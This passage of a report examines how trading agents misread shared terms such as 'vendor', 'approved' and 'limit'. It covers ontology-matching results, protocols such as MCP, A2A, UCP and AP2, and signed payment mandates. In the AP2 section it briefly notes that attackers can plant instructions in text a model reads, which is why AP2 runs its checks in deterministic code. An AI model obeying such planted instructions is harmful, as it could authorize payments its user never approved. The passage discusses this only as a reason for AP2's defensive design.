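| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | Did not enter | | |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Identical names | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

A name that appears in two anatomy ontologies almost always means the same thing in both, but about a quarter of the identical names in the conference ontologies were wrong matches. Purchasing vocabularies are probably more like the conference ontologies, because companies define words like "vendor" and "order" to suit their own procedures, whereas anatomists share a standard terminology.

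The language model mainly helped LogMap avoid wrong matches in anatomy, raising precision from 0.917 to 0.964 while recall hardly changed. Among matchers given no training examples, LogMapLLM also had the highest F-measure on two of five biomedical tasks. Agent-OM was less consistent. On one of these tasks, matching cancer terms, it scored 0.211, compared with 0.782 for LogMapLLM. But it had the best average in a track on archaeological terms in several languages, and was the first system to find any matches between the French and Italian vocabularies.

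In a track on recycling and reuse, every match to which Matcha gave its highest confidence was wrong. All four matchers in this track falsely matched some concepts whose names shared a word.

The results were much worse for the kinds of correspondence that "vendor" requires. A new track called Beyond Equivalence also tested whether one concept includes or overlaps another. Five of its tasks used product classifications, which companies use to sort the goods they buy and sell. On four of the five, even the best matcher had an F-measure below 1 out of 100. The reference alignment between two of these classifications, GPC and UNSPSC, has 19,620 correspondences, of which only 255 are equalities and 17,738 are overlaps. A matcher that looks mainly for equalities will miss nearly all of these correspondences. Agent-OM and LogMapLLM did not enter this track, so the results are little evidence of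 how language models would do.

A correct rule for "vendor" also combines several conditions. OAEI has a track for such complex correspondences. In one example, an accepted paper in one ontology corresponds to a paper with an acceptance decision in the other. Only one system, Matcha, entered the part of the track that uses the basic conference ontologies, and none of the complex correspondences it found was correct.

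OAEI (2026) kept the Beyond Equivalence track for the next campaign, citing growing demand for matching where simple equality is not enough. Language models have improved a great deal since the 2025 campaign, and newer ones may score much higher. But even a perfect system could not match "vendor" correctly if the marketplace had never recorded which checks its sellers pass.

### One wrong correspondence

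An F-measure gives every correspondence the same weight, although some matter far more than others. Suppose the manufacturer and the marketplace have 100 concepts to match. Matcher A returns 100 correspondences, and its only error is to treat the two kinds of vendor as equal. Matcher B returns 90, all correct, including the one for "vendor", but misses ten minor terms, such as "fax number".

| | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
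|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Matcher B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Matcher A scores higher, even though it lets the agent pay sellers that nobody has checked. OAEI also reports a version of the F-measure that favors precision, but A would still score higher, by 0.99 to 0.98. The manufacturer would be better off with B, because its staff can fill in a missing fax number when they need one.

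The manufacturer could instead start from its own rules. It would list every rule that lets an agent pay, ship or sign, note which terms those rules use, and have a person review the correspondences for those terms, which might number ten instead of a hundred. The rule "Pay only vendors" would put "vendor" at the top of the terms to review.

OAEI has also measured how much human mistakes matter. In its interactive track, a matcher can ask a simulated user whether a correspondence is correct. With a user who was always right, the matcher ALIN raised its F-measure on the conference ontologies from 0.665 to 0.79. With a user who was wrong 20% of the time, it scored 0.635, lower than with no user. At a 30% error rate, only about a quarter of the user's "yes" answers were right, because most of the correspondences ALIN asked about were wrong. A reviewer who clicks "yes" after glancing at two columns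 headed "Vendor" could therefore make the matches worse.

### Negotiating and arguing over terms

The methods so far produce an alignment before any business takes place. Two agents that have just met may not have one, so other researchers have looked for ways for agents to agree on correspondences themselves.

In the early 2000s, Sidney Bailin and Walt Truszkowski proposed a protocol for what they called ontology negotiation. An agent that receives an unfamiliar term tries to interpret it and asks the sender to confirm the interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the sender clarifies the term, perhaps with a synonym or a more general term, and the receiver can add what it learns to its own ontology. Bailin and Truszkowski demonstrated the protocol on searches of two scientific archives, one run by NASA and the other by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The protocol depends on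 an agent noticing a conflict, and the manufacturer's agent would have no reason to ask about "vendor" because the word is already in its vocabulary.

Loredana Laera, Valentina Tamma, Terry Payne and colleagues had agents argue over correspondences a matcher had suggested. Each agent ranks the kinds of evidence it trusts, such as names, structure or instances. The marketplace's agent might argue that the two kinds of vendor are equal because their names match. The manufacturer's agent could reply that its vendors have a sanctions check on file and the marketplace's don't. When an agent judges these arguments, one can't defeat another that rests on a kind of evidence the agent ranks higher. The agents adopt a correspondence if both accept it. This gives an agent with strict requirements a way to refuse a convenient match. But if both agents trust names above everything, they will quickly agree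 on the wrong correspondence.

Atencia and Schorlemmer, in *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, objected that such methods still depend on a conventional matcher and settle meanings outside the conversation in which the agents use them. In their example, a buyer asks what an item costs. In a hotel shop the answer is a fixed price, but at the start of a bargaining session it is an opening figure that the seller expects the buyer to counter. An ontology that defines "price" would not capture this difference.

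### Learning a word from the conversation

Atencia and Schorlemmer's agents learn what foreign words mean by trying out interpretations. Each agent has a model of the conversation, which specifies the messages it can expect at each point. When an agent receives a word it doesn't know, it considers only the messages expected at that point as possible meanings. It also rules out any with a different speech act, so it can't interpret a request as a statement.

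The Spanish word *remate* can mean an ending, a shot at goal in football or the award of a lot to the highest bidder. Suppose a bidding agent that knows no Spanish receives *remate* from an auctioneer's agent after the last bid. Its model allows three messages at this point: "sold", "withdrawn" and "another round". With no experience to go on, the agent picks each with a probability of one third.

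If the bidding agent picks "another round", it waits for a new bid although the auctioneer's agent has already finished. The conversation fails, and the bidding agent records nothing. If it picks "sold", both agents finish the conversation. The bidding agent counts this as a success and becomes more likely to choose "sold" next time.

Atencia and Schorlemmer tested three ways to use this record. An agent could always choose the interpretation that had succeeded most often, choose each in proportion to its past successes, or do the latter with some random exploration. The last rule gives an interpretation the probability

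```
p = s × F + (1 − s) / n
```

where *F* is its share of past successes, *n* is the number of possible messages and *s* sets how much the agent relies on experience. If "sold" accounts for 80% of the successes, *s* is 0.9 and there are three options, the agent chooses "sold" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 / 3, or about 75%.

The experiments used five artificial conversation models with between 5 and 80 messages. The two agents followed the same model but treated each other's words as unknown. They needed at most 256 practice conversations to reach a success rate of about 80%. They failed less often when the conversation had fewer messages to choose from and more variety in speech acts and roles, since these helped narrow the options.

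A manufacturer that placed one order a week would need almost five years to hold 256 conversations, and one order in five would still fail. The method also assumes that agents follow established rules, repeat the same kind of conversation and can tell each other whether it succeeded. Atencia and Schorlemmer's agents learned only from successes, because it is hard to tell which of several guesses caused a failure.

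A more serious problem is that an agent counts a conversation as a success if it reaches the end. In the auction, "withdrawn" also ends the conversation, so a bidding agent that interprets *remate* as "withdrawn" records a success, although it has won the lot and doesn't know that it must pay. Atencia and Schorlemmer acknowledged that this is a weak test and suggested also checking whether the parties had kept their commitments, such as payments and deliveries. This would expose the error in the auction, but only after the bidder had missed a payment.

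### Success without understanding

Agents can also succeed repeatedly without agreeing on what their words mean. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues tested this with a simple game in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025). One agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The other hears the signal but can't see the light, and opens or closes a switch that the sender can't see. Both then learn only whether they have won, and they take turns in the two roles. They start with no shared signals and don't know which action goes with which light.

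Suppose the agents win by opening the switch for red and closing it for green. They could end up with these habits:

| | Signal for red | Signal for green | Action on hearing "ba" | Action on hearing "du" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | ba | du | Close | Open |
| Agent B | du | ba | Open | Close |

When A sees red, it sends "ba", and B correctly opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends "du", and A correctly opens the switch. They also win every time the light is green. Yet "ba" means red when A sends it and green when B does. If A received "ba", it would do the opposite of what B does.

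Kondylidis and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with pairs of agents. By the end of the first phase, the pairs won every round, but the receiver did what the sender would have done in only 49% of rounds. They then added a third agent to each pair. A newcomer that hears "ba" from both A and B can't tell whether it means red or green. After another 10,000 rounds, the groups earned only 80% of the maximum reward on average, and pairs whose agents had misunderstood each other caused most of the shortfall.

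Groups that began with three agents rarely had this problem, as long as every agent played with every other. The receiver's action matched the sender's intention 98% of the time, and the groups coped well with a fourth agent. But when two of the three agents never played with each other, the figure fell to 50%. Agents also misunderstood each other in about half the runs of a test with two pairs, where each agent played only with members of the other pair.

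This last arrangement resembles a market, where buyers mostly talk to sellers and sellers to buyers. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest a team of three agents that all interact with each other, so that anyone who communicates successfully with one of them can be presumed to share its meanings. In trade, such a team might include an agent that both buys and sells. The game is far simpler than trade, with two lights and two actions, or three of each in a follow-up. Real companies also usually start with a common language, but like the players, companies can't see what the other side does with a message.

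The manufacturer could therefore buy from the marketplace for years without discovering the mismatch over "vendor". Most unchecked sellers are probably honest, so the parts arrive and the payments clear. If the matching system learned from completed orders, each one would strengthen the wrong correspondence.

### Whether a shared ontology must come first

Researchers disagree about whether agents need a shared ontology before they can do business or can develop shared meanings as they go. The US Department of Defense's experience counts against a comprehensive ontology. Gannon and colleagues report that in 1991 it set out to standardize nearly a million data elements. By 2000 it had registered 12,000, most of which other systems seldom reused, and it gave up. Atencia and Schorlemmer argue that the effort needed for precise global agreement rises quickly with the number of agents. They add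 that even agents with a shared ontology will run into mismatches, because nobody can foresee every use of a term.

Smaller standards have done better. The same department agreed on a format for weather data with about 1,000 attributes, although this took five years. A standard for reporting the locations of targets had only 13 attributes, and more than 40 systems adopted it. COIN asks organizations to agree on even less, for example only that a person has a weight, and to declare the rest themselves. It still needs some agreement in advance, as do Atencia and Schorlemmer's agents, which must share an idea of when a conversation has succeeded.

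The two approaches suit different words. An agent can safely learn that "accommodation" means "hotel" from a few failed conversations, because each failure is obvious at once and does little harm. It can't learn the meaning of "vendor" this way, because a payment to a sanctioned company may look like a success until an investigator finds it. Companies therefore have good reason to agree in advance on the meanings of terms that control payments and let agents work out the others. Atencia and Schorlemmer see their method as complementing conventional matching.

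If the manufacturer's agent uses a language model, it could ask the marketplace, "What checks does a seller pass before you list it as a vendor?" Or it could avoid relying on the marketplace's meaning of "vendor" by asking for the seller's registered company name and bank details so that the manufacturer can run its own checks.

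## Current agent protocols: what they define and what they leave open

A purchasing agent can ask a marketplace what it means by "vendor" only if they share a protocol. Technology companies have published many protocols since 2024, and four are especially relevant to trade. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a stock database, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) cover online purchases, from choosing the goods to placing the order. UCP defines some of its terms precisely, but all four leave much of a deal's meaning to ordinary language or company policy.

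### Who runs the protocols and who uses them

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and the latest version dates from July 28, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's software kits have quadrupled this year to more than 400 million. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog gives a figure close to half a billion. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so download counts don't measure how many companies use MCP.

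Google launched A2A in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also runs MCP. Common protocols should save companies from building a custom connection for each system they deal with, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support A2A and that Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and agents inside apps. The foundation had 247 members by August, with Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo among the newest, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

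OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced ACP in 2025, and Google leads UCP. The comparison below uses Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints*, as it stood in January 2026, and UCP's *Checkout Capability*, as it stood in August. The newest examples in the UCP document have the version date April 8, 2026. Neither document includes usage figures.

Even the protocols' abbreviations are ambiguous. *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 agent protocols, covers three others called ACP. One of them, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, merged into A2A in 2025. *Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "A2A" for messages between agents in general and adds a footnote to distinguish this use from Google's protocol.

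### One purchase through UCP

Suppose the distributor sells its bearings through UCP. The pump manufacturer's agent runs on a shopping platform that also supports UCP.

The distributor publishes a profile at a fixed address on its website, listing what its system can do and how it takes payment. The platform also has a profile, and the two sides use only the capabilities listed in both. If the platform lacks the extension for delivery options, the checkout will not include them. Each capability has a dated version and a name, such as `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout`. Comparing names works better here than it did for "vendor", because each name refers to one published specification.

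The agent creates a checkout with an item number and a quantity. A shortened reply might look like this:

```
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "currency": "USD",
  "line_items": [
    {"item": {"id": "6204", "price": 1450}, "quantity": 500}
  ],
  "totals": [
    {"type": "subtotal", "amount": 725000},
    {"type": "total", "amount": 725000}
  ],
  "messages": [
    {"type": "error", "code": "field_required",
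     "path": "$.buyer.email", "severity": "recoverable",
     "content": "Buyer email is required"}
  ]
}
```

The purchase can then go through these states:

1. `incomplete`: The agent adds the missing e-mail address and sends the checkout back.
2. `requires_escalation`: The distributor wants a person to approve any order over $500. Its reply contains a link, which the agent passes to a manager at the manufacturer. The manager can review and place the order on the distributor's website.
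3. `ready_for_complete`: If the order needs no such approval, the checkout reaches this state instead, and the platform can submit the order.
4. `complete_in_progress`: The distributor's system is processing the order.
5. `completed`: The distributor has recorded the order and returns an order number.

A checkout can also end as `canceled`, for instance because it has expired. Unless the distributor sets another deadline, this happens after six hours.

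Under UCP, an agent may fill the basket and choose a delivery address. A person must then place the order through an ordinary, predictable interface that doesn't rely on a language model, unless both sides support AP2, a protocol for signed payment authorizations.

### Translating between UCP and ACP

ACP has five checkout statuses and UCP has six. Stripe lists ACP's statuses without defining each one, so the matches below are based partly on the names and on Stripe's sample messages.

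| Situation | UCP | ACP |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing or wrong | `incomplete` | `not_ready_for_payment` |
| A person must supply information or approve the order | `requires_escalation` | No separate status |
| The agent can submit the order | `ready_for_complete` | `ready_for_payment` |
| The seller is processing the order | `complete_in_progress` | Probably `in_progress` |
| The purchase has gone through | `completed` | `completed` |
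| The checkout has ended without a purchase | `canceled` | `canceled` |

If the manufacturer's agent used ACP and the distributor used UCP, they would need a bridge, a program that translates between the two protocols. The bearings cost $7,250, so the distributor's $500 rule would put the checkout in `requires_escalation`. The bridge might translate this as `not_ready_for_payment`, and the manufacturer's agent would look for a missing detail although the order is complete. If the bridge translated it as `ready_for_payment` instead, the agent might try to pay before the manager had seen the order. ACP's documented reply also has no counterpart to UCP's handover link, so the bridge would have to put the link somewhere else.

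Both protocols use the word "canceled", but their documents illustrate it differently. UCP describes a canceled checkout as invalid or expired and suggests starting a new one if needed, though the buyer can also cancel deliberately. Stripe's sample shows a customer who changed their mind. If the checkout expires overnight, before the manager approves the order the next morning, an ACP agent that receives only `canceled` could conclude that somebody called off the purchase. Conversely, a UCP agent could start a new checkout for goods the customer no longer wants.

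ACP requires payment details to complete a checkout, but UCP makes them optional. A distributor that invoices its customers could therefore report a UCP checkout as `completed` before receiving any money. If the bridge passes that status on unchanged, the manufacturer's accounting software might record the order as paid.

Protocols can also differ on what an omitted field means. In UCP, each update replaces the whole checkout, so the agent has to send everything again. ACP makes the item list optional in an update, which suggests that leaving the list out means "no change". If an ACP agent sends only a new delivery option and the bridge forwards just that, the distributor's system could drop the bearings from the order.

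A bridge could keep a copy of the full checkout and attach the original UCP message to each translation. A language-model agent could then read why the checkout had stopped, but a conventional program that looked only at the status would still have to rely on the bridge's translation of it, which might be wrong.

### What UCP settles

UCP prevents several of the mismatches described earlier. It expresses amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so $7,250.00 is 725000. The yen has no smaller unit, so 7,250 yen is 7250, while 7,250 Kuwaiti dinars is 7250000 because a dinar has 1,000 parts. The buyer's agent may state a preferred currency, but the seller sets it. The seller's reply includes a currency field, whereas Mars Climate Orbiter's thruster files had no field that gave the navigation software their units. A buyer's agent that reads the currency field can't mistake a price in euros for one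 in dollars.

The agent must also not complete a purchase on its own if the subtotal, shipping, taxes and other entries don't add up to the total. It can't substitute its own sum, and should instead reject the checkout or ask a person to review it.

Each error comes with a severity that tells the agent what to do:

| Severity | Prescribed action |
|---|---|
| `recoverable` | Correct the checkout and try again |
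| `requires_buyer_input` | Hand over to a person, who supplies missing information |
| `requires_buyer_review` | Hand over to a person, who approves an otherwise complete order |
| `unrecoverable` | Start again with a new checkout or different inputs, or hand over to a person |

The two middle rows separate cases that a single "needs attention" status would combine. If the distributor needs a delivery window, somebody at the manufacturer has to choose one, but if it needs approval for a large order, the manager only has to say yes or no.

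UCP also distinguishes a buyer's claims from verified facts. Suppose the agent claims that the manufacturer belongs to the distributor's discount scheme. The distributor may show the lower price during checkout, but the purchase can't go through until the distributor verifies the claim or the agent withdraws it. The two companies still have to decide what counts as proof.

An agent can misread these replies if it looks at only one field. In UCP's example of a failed discount claim, the reply contains an error and two status fields, `"status": "success"` and `"status": "ready_for_complete"`. The first means only that the reply contains the expected data, while the second describes the checkout. The agent learns from the error message that the purchase has not gone through. A programmer who took "success" to mean that the manufacturer had bought the bearings would be making the same mistake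 as one who treated a 997 acknowledgement as a promise to deliver.

### What stays in free text and company policy

Much of what the manufacturer and distributor could disagree about lies outside these rules:

- **Products.** An item has an identifier, a title, a price and perhaps a picture. The identifier "should be recognized" by both sides, but UCP does not establish that they mean the same product by it. The number 6204 gives a bearing's dimensions and doesn't reveal whether it has seals.
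- **Delivery.** The seller describes each delivery option in words and may add an earliest and latest "fulfillment date". The checkout document doesn't specify whether goods must leave the warehouse or arrive by then, or what happens if they are late.
- **Returns.** The seller can link to a refund policy, and UCP labels the link. The terms themselves are on the linked page.
- **The buyer's purpose.** An agent can include a note such as "looking for a gift under $50". The seller has to guess whether the limit covers shipping.
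- **Approval rules.** Each seller decides which orders a person must review. A $7,250 order could go straight through at one distributor and need a manager's approval at another.

Under UCP, the business that runs the checkout remains the merchant of record, the company formally responsible for the sale. This suggests that "the vendor" is the distributor rather than the firm that made the bearings. But UCP doesn't specify who pays to return a defective bearing, and the linked policy might still assign that cost to "the vendor".

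UCP's definition of "completed" is also ambiguous: an order "placed successfully". In EDI terms, the manufacturer knows that the distributor has received its purchase order. The distributor's terms of service determine whether it has also agreed to deliver, as it might with an 855 acknowledgment. A distributor that checks its stock only after the checkout could report `completed` with no bearings in the warehouse.

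### An A2A task

A2A covers any kind of work that one agent delegates to another, so it defines even less about a purchase. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The manufacturer's agent can't see the tools, memory or plans of the distributor's agent. It sees a published "agent card", the messages it receives and the state of each task.

The agent card describes the agent and its skills. Fields such as the address and supported versions are precise, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the agent's description as human-readable text that helps people and other agents understand its purpose. Ghumare compares the sample requests listed for each skill to advertising copy. Since version 1.0, companies can sign their cards. A signature helps prove who published a card, but it doesn't show whether the two sides understand its wording the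 same way.

Suppose the distributor's card lists two skills, "order approval" and "order placement". The manufacturer's agent sends "Please get 500 of item 6204 approved for November 16." According to Workato's *A2A Protocol*, a sender can't direct a message to a particular skill, and the receiving agent chooses one based on the wording. The distributor's agent chooses "order approval", runs a credit check and marks the task `COMPLETED`.

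Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines this state as meaning that a task has "finished successfully", which is true of the credit check. But the manufacturer's agent treats the task as buying bearings. Because the state refers to the task, the two agents can interpret it differently if they disagree about what the task was.

The agents can't repair the error within the same task, because A2A rejects any further message to a completed task. The manufacturer's agent has to start a new one. A2A also lets an agent answer a simple request with a single message instead of a task. In that case, the manufacturer might receive the word "approved" with no task state.

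A2A has a state for questions, `INPUT_REQUIRED`, which the distributor's agent could use to ask whether the manufacturer wants a credit check or a purchase. This helps only if the agent detects that the request could mean either. The state covers both missing information and requests for confirmation, which UCP separates.

A2A handles differences between its own versions better. A calling agent must name the A2A version it uses, and if it names none, the receiving agent assumes version 0.3. If the receiving agent doesn't support the version, it returns an error, whereas Knight Capital's eighth server accepted the new flag and gave it the old meaning. But A2A's version number covers the message format, so it doesn't change when the distributor redefines "approved".

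### An MCP tool description

With MCP, the distributor could instead offer its ordering system as a tool. The manufacturer's agent would receive a description like this one:

```
{
  "name": "reserve_stock",
  "description": "Reserves bearings for approved customers.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "item": {"type": "string"},
      "quantity": {"type": "integer"}
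    },
    "required": ["item", "quantity"]
  }
}
```

Software can check that the agent supplies an item and a whole number. But the schema doesn't specify whether 500 means single bearings or boxes of ten, or how long a reservation lasts, so the agent has to infer both from the name and a one-sentence English description. A capable model would probably read a longer description correctly, but MCP can't ensure that the distributor writes one that mentions that a reservation lapses after an hour.

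The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol makes it easier for a tool to ask questions before acting. The tool returns `input_required` with its questions, and the agent's software repeats the original request with the answers attached. The head of product at the database company Supabase, quoted by the protocol project, wants to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. The distributor's tool could ask, "Reserve 500 boxes, or 5,000 bearings in total?" Someone at the distributor would first have to anticipate the confusion or let a language model look for it.

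### Strong on format, weak on meaning

*Beyond Message Passing* found the same imbalance when it rated its 18 protocols on nine features, from basic transport to checks on meaning. Twelve protocols explicitly supported message schemas, but only three explicitly supported clarification: A2A, Agora (described below) and PXP, a research protocol in which a person and a model compare their predictions and explanations.

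The survey based these ratings on specifications rather than observations of agents trading, and it describes them as interpretive. It gave MCP no credit for clarification, which seems too harsh now that MCP tools can ask for input mid-request. It also criticized generic error codes for not distinguishing a refusal from a technical fault, but A2A's current states separate `REJECTED` from `FAILED`. The survey did not cover UCP or the commerce protocol ACP. UCP's rules on money and errors would probably have scored well.

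The broader finding is still convincing. When a protocol doesn't define a term, each company explains it in its own agent's instructions or in adapter software, neither of which the counterparty sees. Older languages such as FIPA ACL at least labelled a message as a proposal or a statement of fact. According to the survey, a language model may confuse the two, so a distributor's tentative offer could reach the manufacturer's software as a settled price.

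Xu and colleagues describe the same limit in a newer system they propose, a six-layer stack for communication and payment between agents. They built a prototype in which one agent pays another for an image. The top layer, "Semantic Interoperability", standardizes machine-checkable formats, but they acknowledge leaving deeper agreement on meaning to future research.

### A layer for negotiating meaning

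*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proposes adding a semantic layer above protocols such as A2A and MCP. Two agents would first find a shared context, meaning a versioned schema for their subject, and lock it for the conversation. One agent would offer the contexts it supports, the other would select one, and the first would confirm.

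The layer then checks each message against the context before the agents act. For example, an agent asks for a flight from Los Angeles to New York next Tuesday. The context requires a code for the destination airport, and New York has several airports. The layer finds the origin and the date but marks the destination as ambiguous, so it sends a formal question about that one field.

Fleming and colleagues tested this checking step on two existing datasets. One contains general-knowledge questions, some with more than one valid interpretation. The other contains flight bookings, which count as ambiguous if the customer hasn't named an airline. The researchers compared three methods: the model guesses, the model decides whether to ask, or the semantic layer checks the request and asks about unresolved fields. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous requests each method got right.

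| Dataset | Model | Guess | Model decides whether to ask | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Claude Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| Questions | Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Flights | Claude Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Flights | Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

The semantic layer did best in every row, but much of the gain over guessing came from asking for clarification. To isolate the effect of the schema, Fleming and colleagues reran the layer on Claude Sonnet without its list of possible interpretations. On flights, accuracy stayed at 72%, since a model doesn't need a list of airlines to detect that the customer hasn't chosen one. On a sample of 300 questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, below the 41% the model achieved when it decided whether to ask.

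The list therefore helps most when an ambiguity is hard to notice, and in trade someone would have to write it beforehand. The test was also easier than real business because a program that always had the right answer replied to every question, and the flight data covered only one booking service. Fleming and colleagues ran each test once and did not test the opening negotiation over a shared context.

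A mismatch over "approved" would be harder to catch. If the shared purchasing schema lists "approved" as one permitted status, the layer will find exactly one match and flag nothing. It would catch the mismatch only if the schema's writers had already split the status into "credit approved" and "order accepted".

### Linked vocabularies and agents' own protocols

The Language Model Operating System (LMOS), a project of the open-source Eclipse Foundation, links terms to published vocabularies instead. Its agent descriptions use JSON-LD, a format in which a word can point to a definition elsewhere. The manufacturer's "vendor" could point to "supplier that has passed sanctions and bank checks", and the marketplace's to "account that lists goods". Software could then detect that the two companies use the same word for different concepts.

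Like the declarations in COIN, the links would reveal this difference without resolving it, and they do not ensure that a company follows the definition it points to. LMOS also requires each agent to sign its description, so the manufacturer could at least prove which definition the marketplace had published. The survey describes this design in detail but reports no test of whether it reduces misunderstandings.

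Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets agents write their own protocols. For their first order, the manufacturer's and distributor's agents would discuss terms in ordinary language. They could then record what they agreed in a "protocol document", for instance that "approved" means the distributor has reserved the goods and must deliver them. Each agent writes a short program that follows the document. Later orders include the document's hash, a code calculated from its text, and the programs handle these orders without a language model. If an order doesn't fit the document, the agents go back to ordinary language.

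The hash would expose some version problems, because changing even one word of the document changes it. A seller couldn't mistake an old edition for the new one, as could happen with the EDI reply code AT. But each agent turns the document into a program separately. The distributor's program might count goods still on order from the factory as "reserved", while the manufacturer's treats "reserved" goods as being on a shelf.

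Agora's developers have built and demonstrated the system. According to *Beyond Message Passing*, agents needed language models less often as they reused documents, and costs fell considerably. The survey takes this as a sign that shared meaning can last and spread. That conclusion goes too far, because two programs that disagree about what "reserved" means would save just as much money by reusing a document. In Kondylidis and colleagues' game, players also won every round while using the same signals in opposite ways.

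### Whether capable models make a formal layer unnecessary

Language models might make this machinery unnecessary. A capable agent can read the distributor's refund policy, notice that it never defines "vendor" and ask who pays for returns. It can do the same for terms that no standards committee foresaw. The flight results offer some support, since both models did far better when they could ask than when they guessed, even without a schema. Models have also improved since Fleming and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026.

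The results on general-knowledge questions are less encouraging. When Claude Sonnet could decide whether to ask, it averaged only 1.10 calls per ambiguous question. Since asking takes at least one extra call, it probably asked about no more than one question in ten. It asked readily about flights, but needed almost three calls per ambiguous booking, compared with one for the semantic layer. Two extra calls would cost almost nothing on an order of 500 bearings, but they might matter more for a marketplace that handles millions of small purchases.

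Agents built on better models will probably ask for clarification more often when it is needed, but they could still miss a difference in meaning when a word seems clear to both sides, like "approved" in the bearings order.

Agents that do ask also need somewhere to record the answer. UCP can run over A2A, so the manufacturer's agent could ask who pays for returns before it completes the purchase. But UCP's checkout has no standard field for a side agreement. If the distributor promised to cover return shipping, that promise would stay in the conversation, and the order would still link to the general refund policy.

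## Signed payment mandates: what "limit" means

Payments need a firmer record than a conversation between two agents. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. A mandate can contain constraints, or conditions a purchase must meet, such as a maximum amount. Software can check these constraints reliably, but the agent first has to translate the user's instructions into them, and a word like "limit" can be translated in several ways.

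### Buying a monitor for "up to $500"

A user tells a shopping agent to buy a computer monitor for "up to $500". The agent finds one for $479. Tax adds $38.32 and shipping adds $15, which brings the total to $532.32. Whether the agent may buy the monitor depends on what the limit covers.

The table includes two variations. In one, the agent has already bought a $45 cable. In the other, a Canadian store charges the same amounts in Canadian dollars, at an assumed rate of 70 US cents per Canadian dollar.

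| What the limit covers | Amount that counts | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's price | $479.00 | Yes |
| Price and shipping | $494.00 | Yes |
| Price and tax | $517.32 | No |
| The total | $532.32 | No |
| The prices of everything the agent buys | $524.00 | No |
| The total in Canada, with a limit in US dollars | US$372.62 | Yes |
| The total in Canada, with a limit in the store's currency | C$532.32 | No |

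A user who has been comparing monitors online probably means the listed price. A user with $500 left in the bank means the total.

### How AP2 works

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, a post on Google's developer forum, names two of the original records, an Intent Mandate for the user's instructions and a Cart Mandate for a specific basket. The original version had no standard field for a budget. In April 2026, a contributor called ravyg was still waiting for a review of a proposal to add one.

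The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains constraints on a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, while a closed mandate authorizes one specific purchase.

Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, would develop the protocol further.

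AP2 divides a purchase among five roles, although one company may play several:

- The **shopping agent** finds the monitor and places the order.
- The **merchant** sells it.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment for the merchant.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen that shows the user a mandate and asks for approval. It may not use a language model.

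According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet prevent attackers from planting instructions in the text a model reads, so AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore runs all checks on mandates in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input.

If the user is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout for the monitor.
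2. The trusted surface shows the user the closed mandates, and the user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and releases a credential for this payment.
4. The agent sends the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the mandate matches its checkout.
5. The payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout and processes the payment.

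The limit hardly matters here, because the user sees the total of $532.32 and can accept or decline it. It matters when the user is absent and has signed open mandates in advance. These mandates name a digital key belonging to the agent. Once the agent has found a monitor, it signs the closed mandates with that key and presents them with the open ones.

| Who checks | User present | User absent |
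|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The user's approval of this checkout | The user's open mandate, the agent's signature, and the constraints on merchants and goods |
| Wallet and, where involved, card network | The user's approval of this payment | The user's open mandate, the agent's signature, and the constraints on the payment |
| Payment processor | That the credential belongs to this checkout | The same |

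A hash of the checkout links the two mandates, so an attacker can't attach a payment to a different order. *AP2 Human-Present*, a report filed on the project's GitHub page, found that the earlier version let a payment go through for an amount that differed from the approved cart. The current rules contain no explicit instruction to compare the amount in the Payment Mandate with the checkout's total, though a merchant that charges the total would presumably notice a difference.

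### Testing the monitor against the constraints

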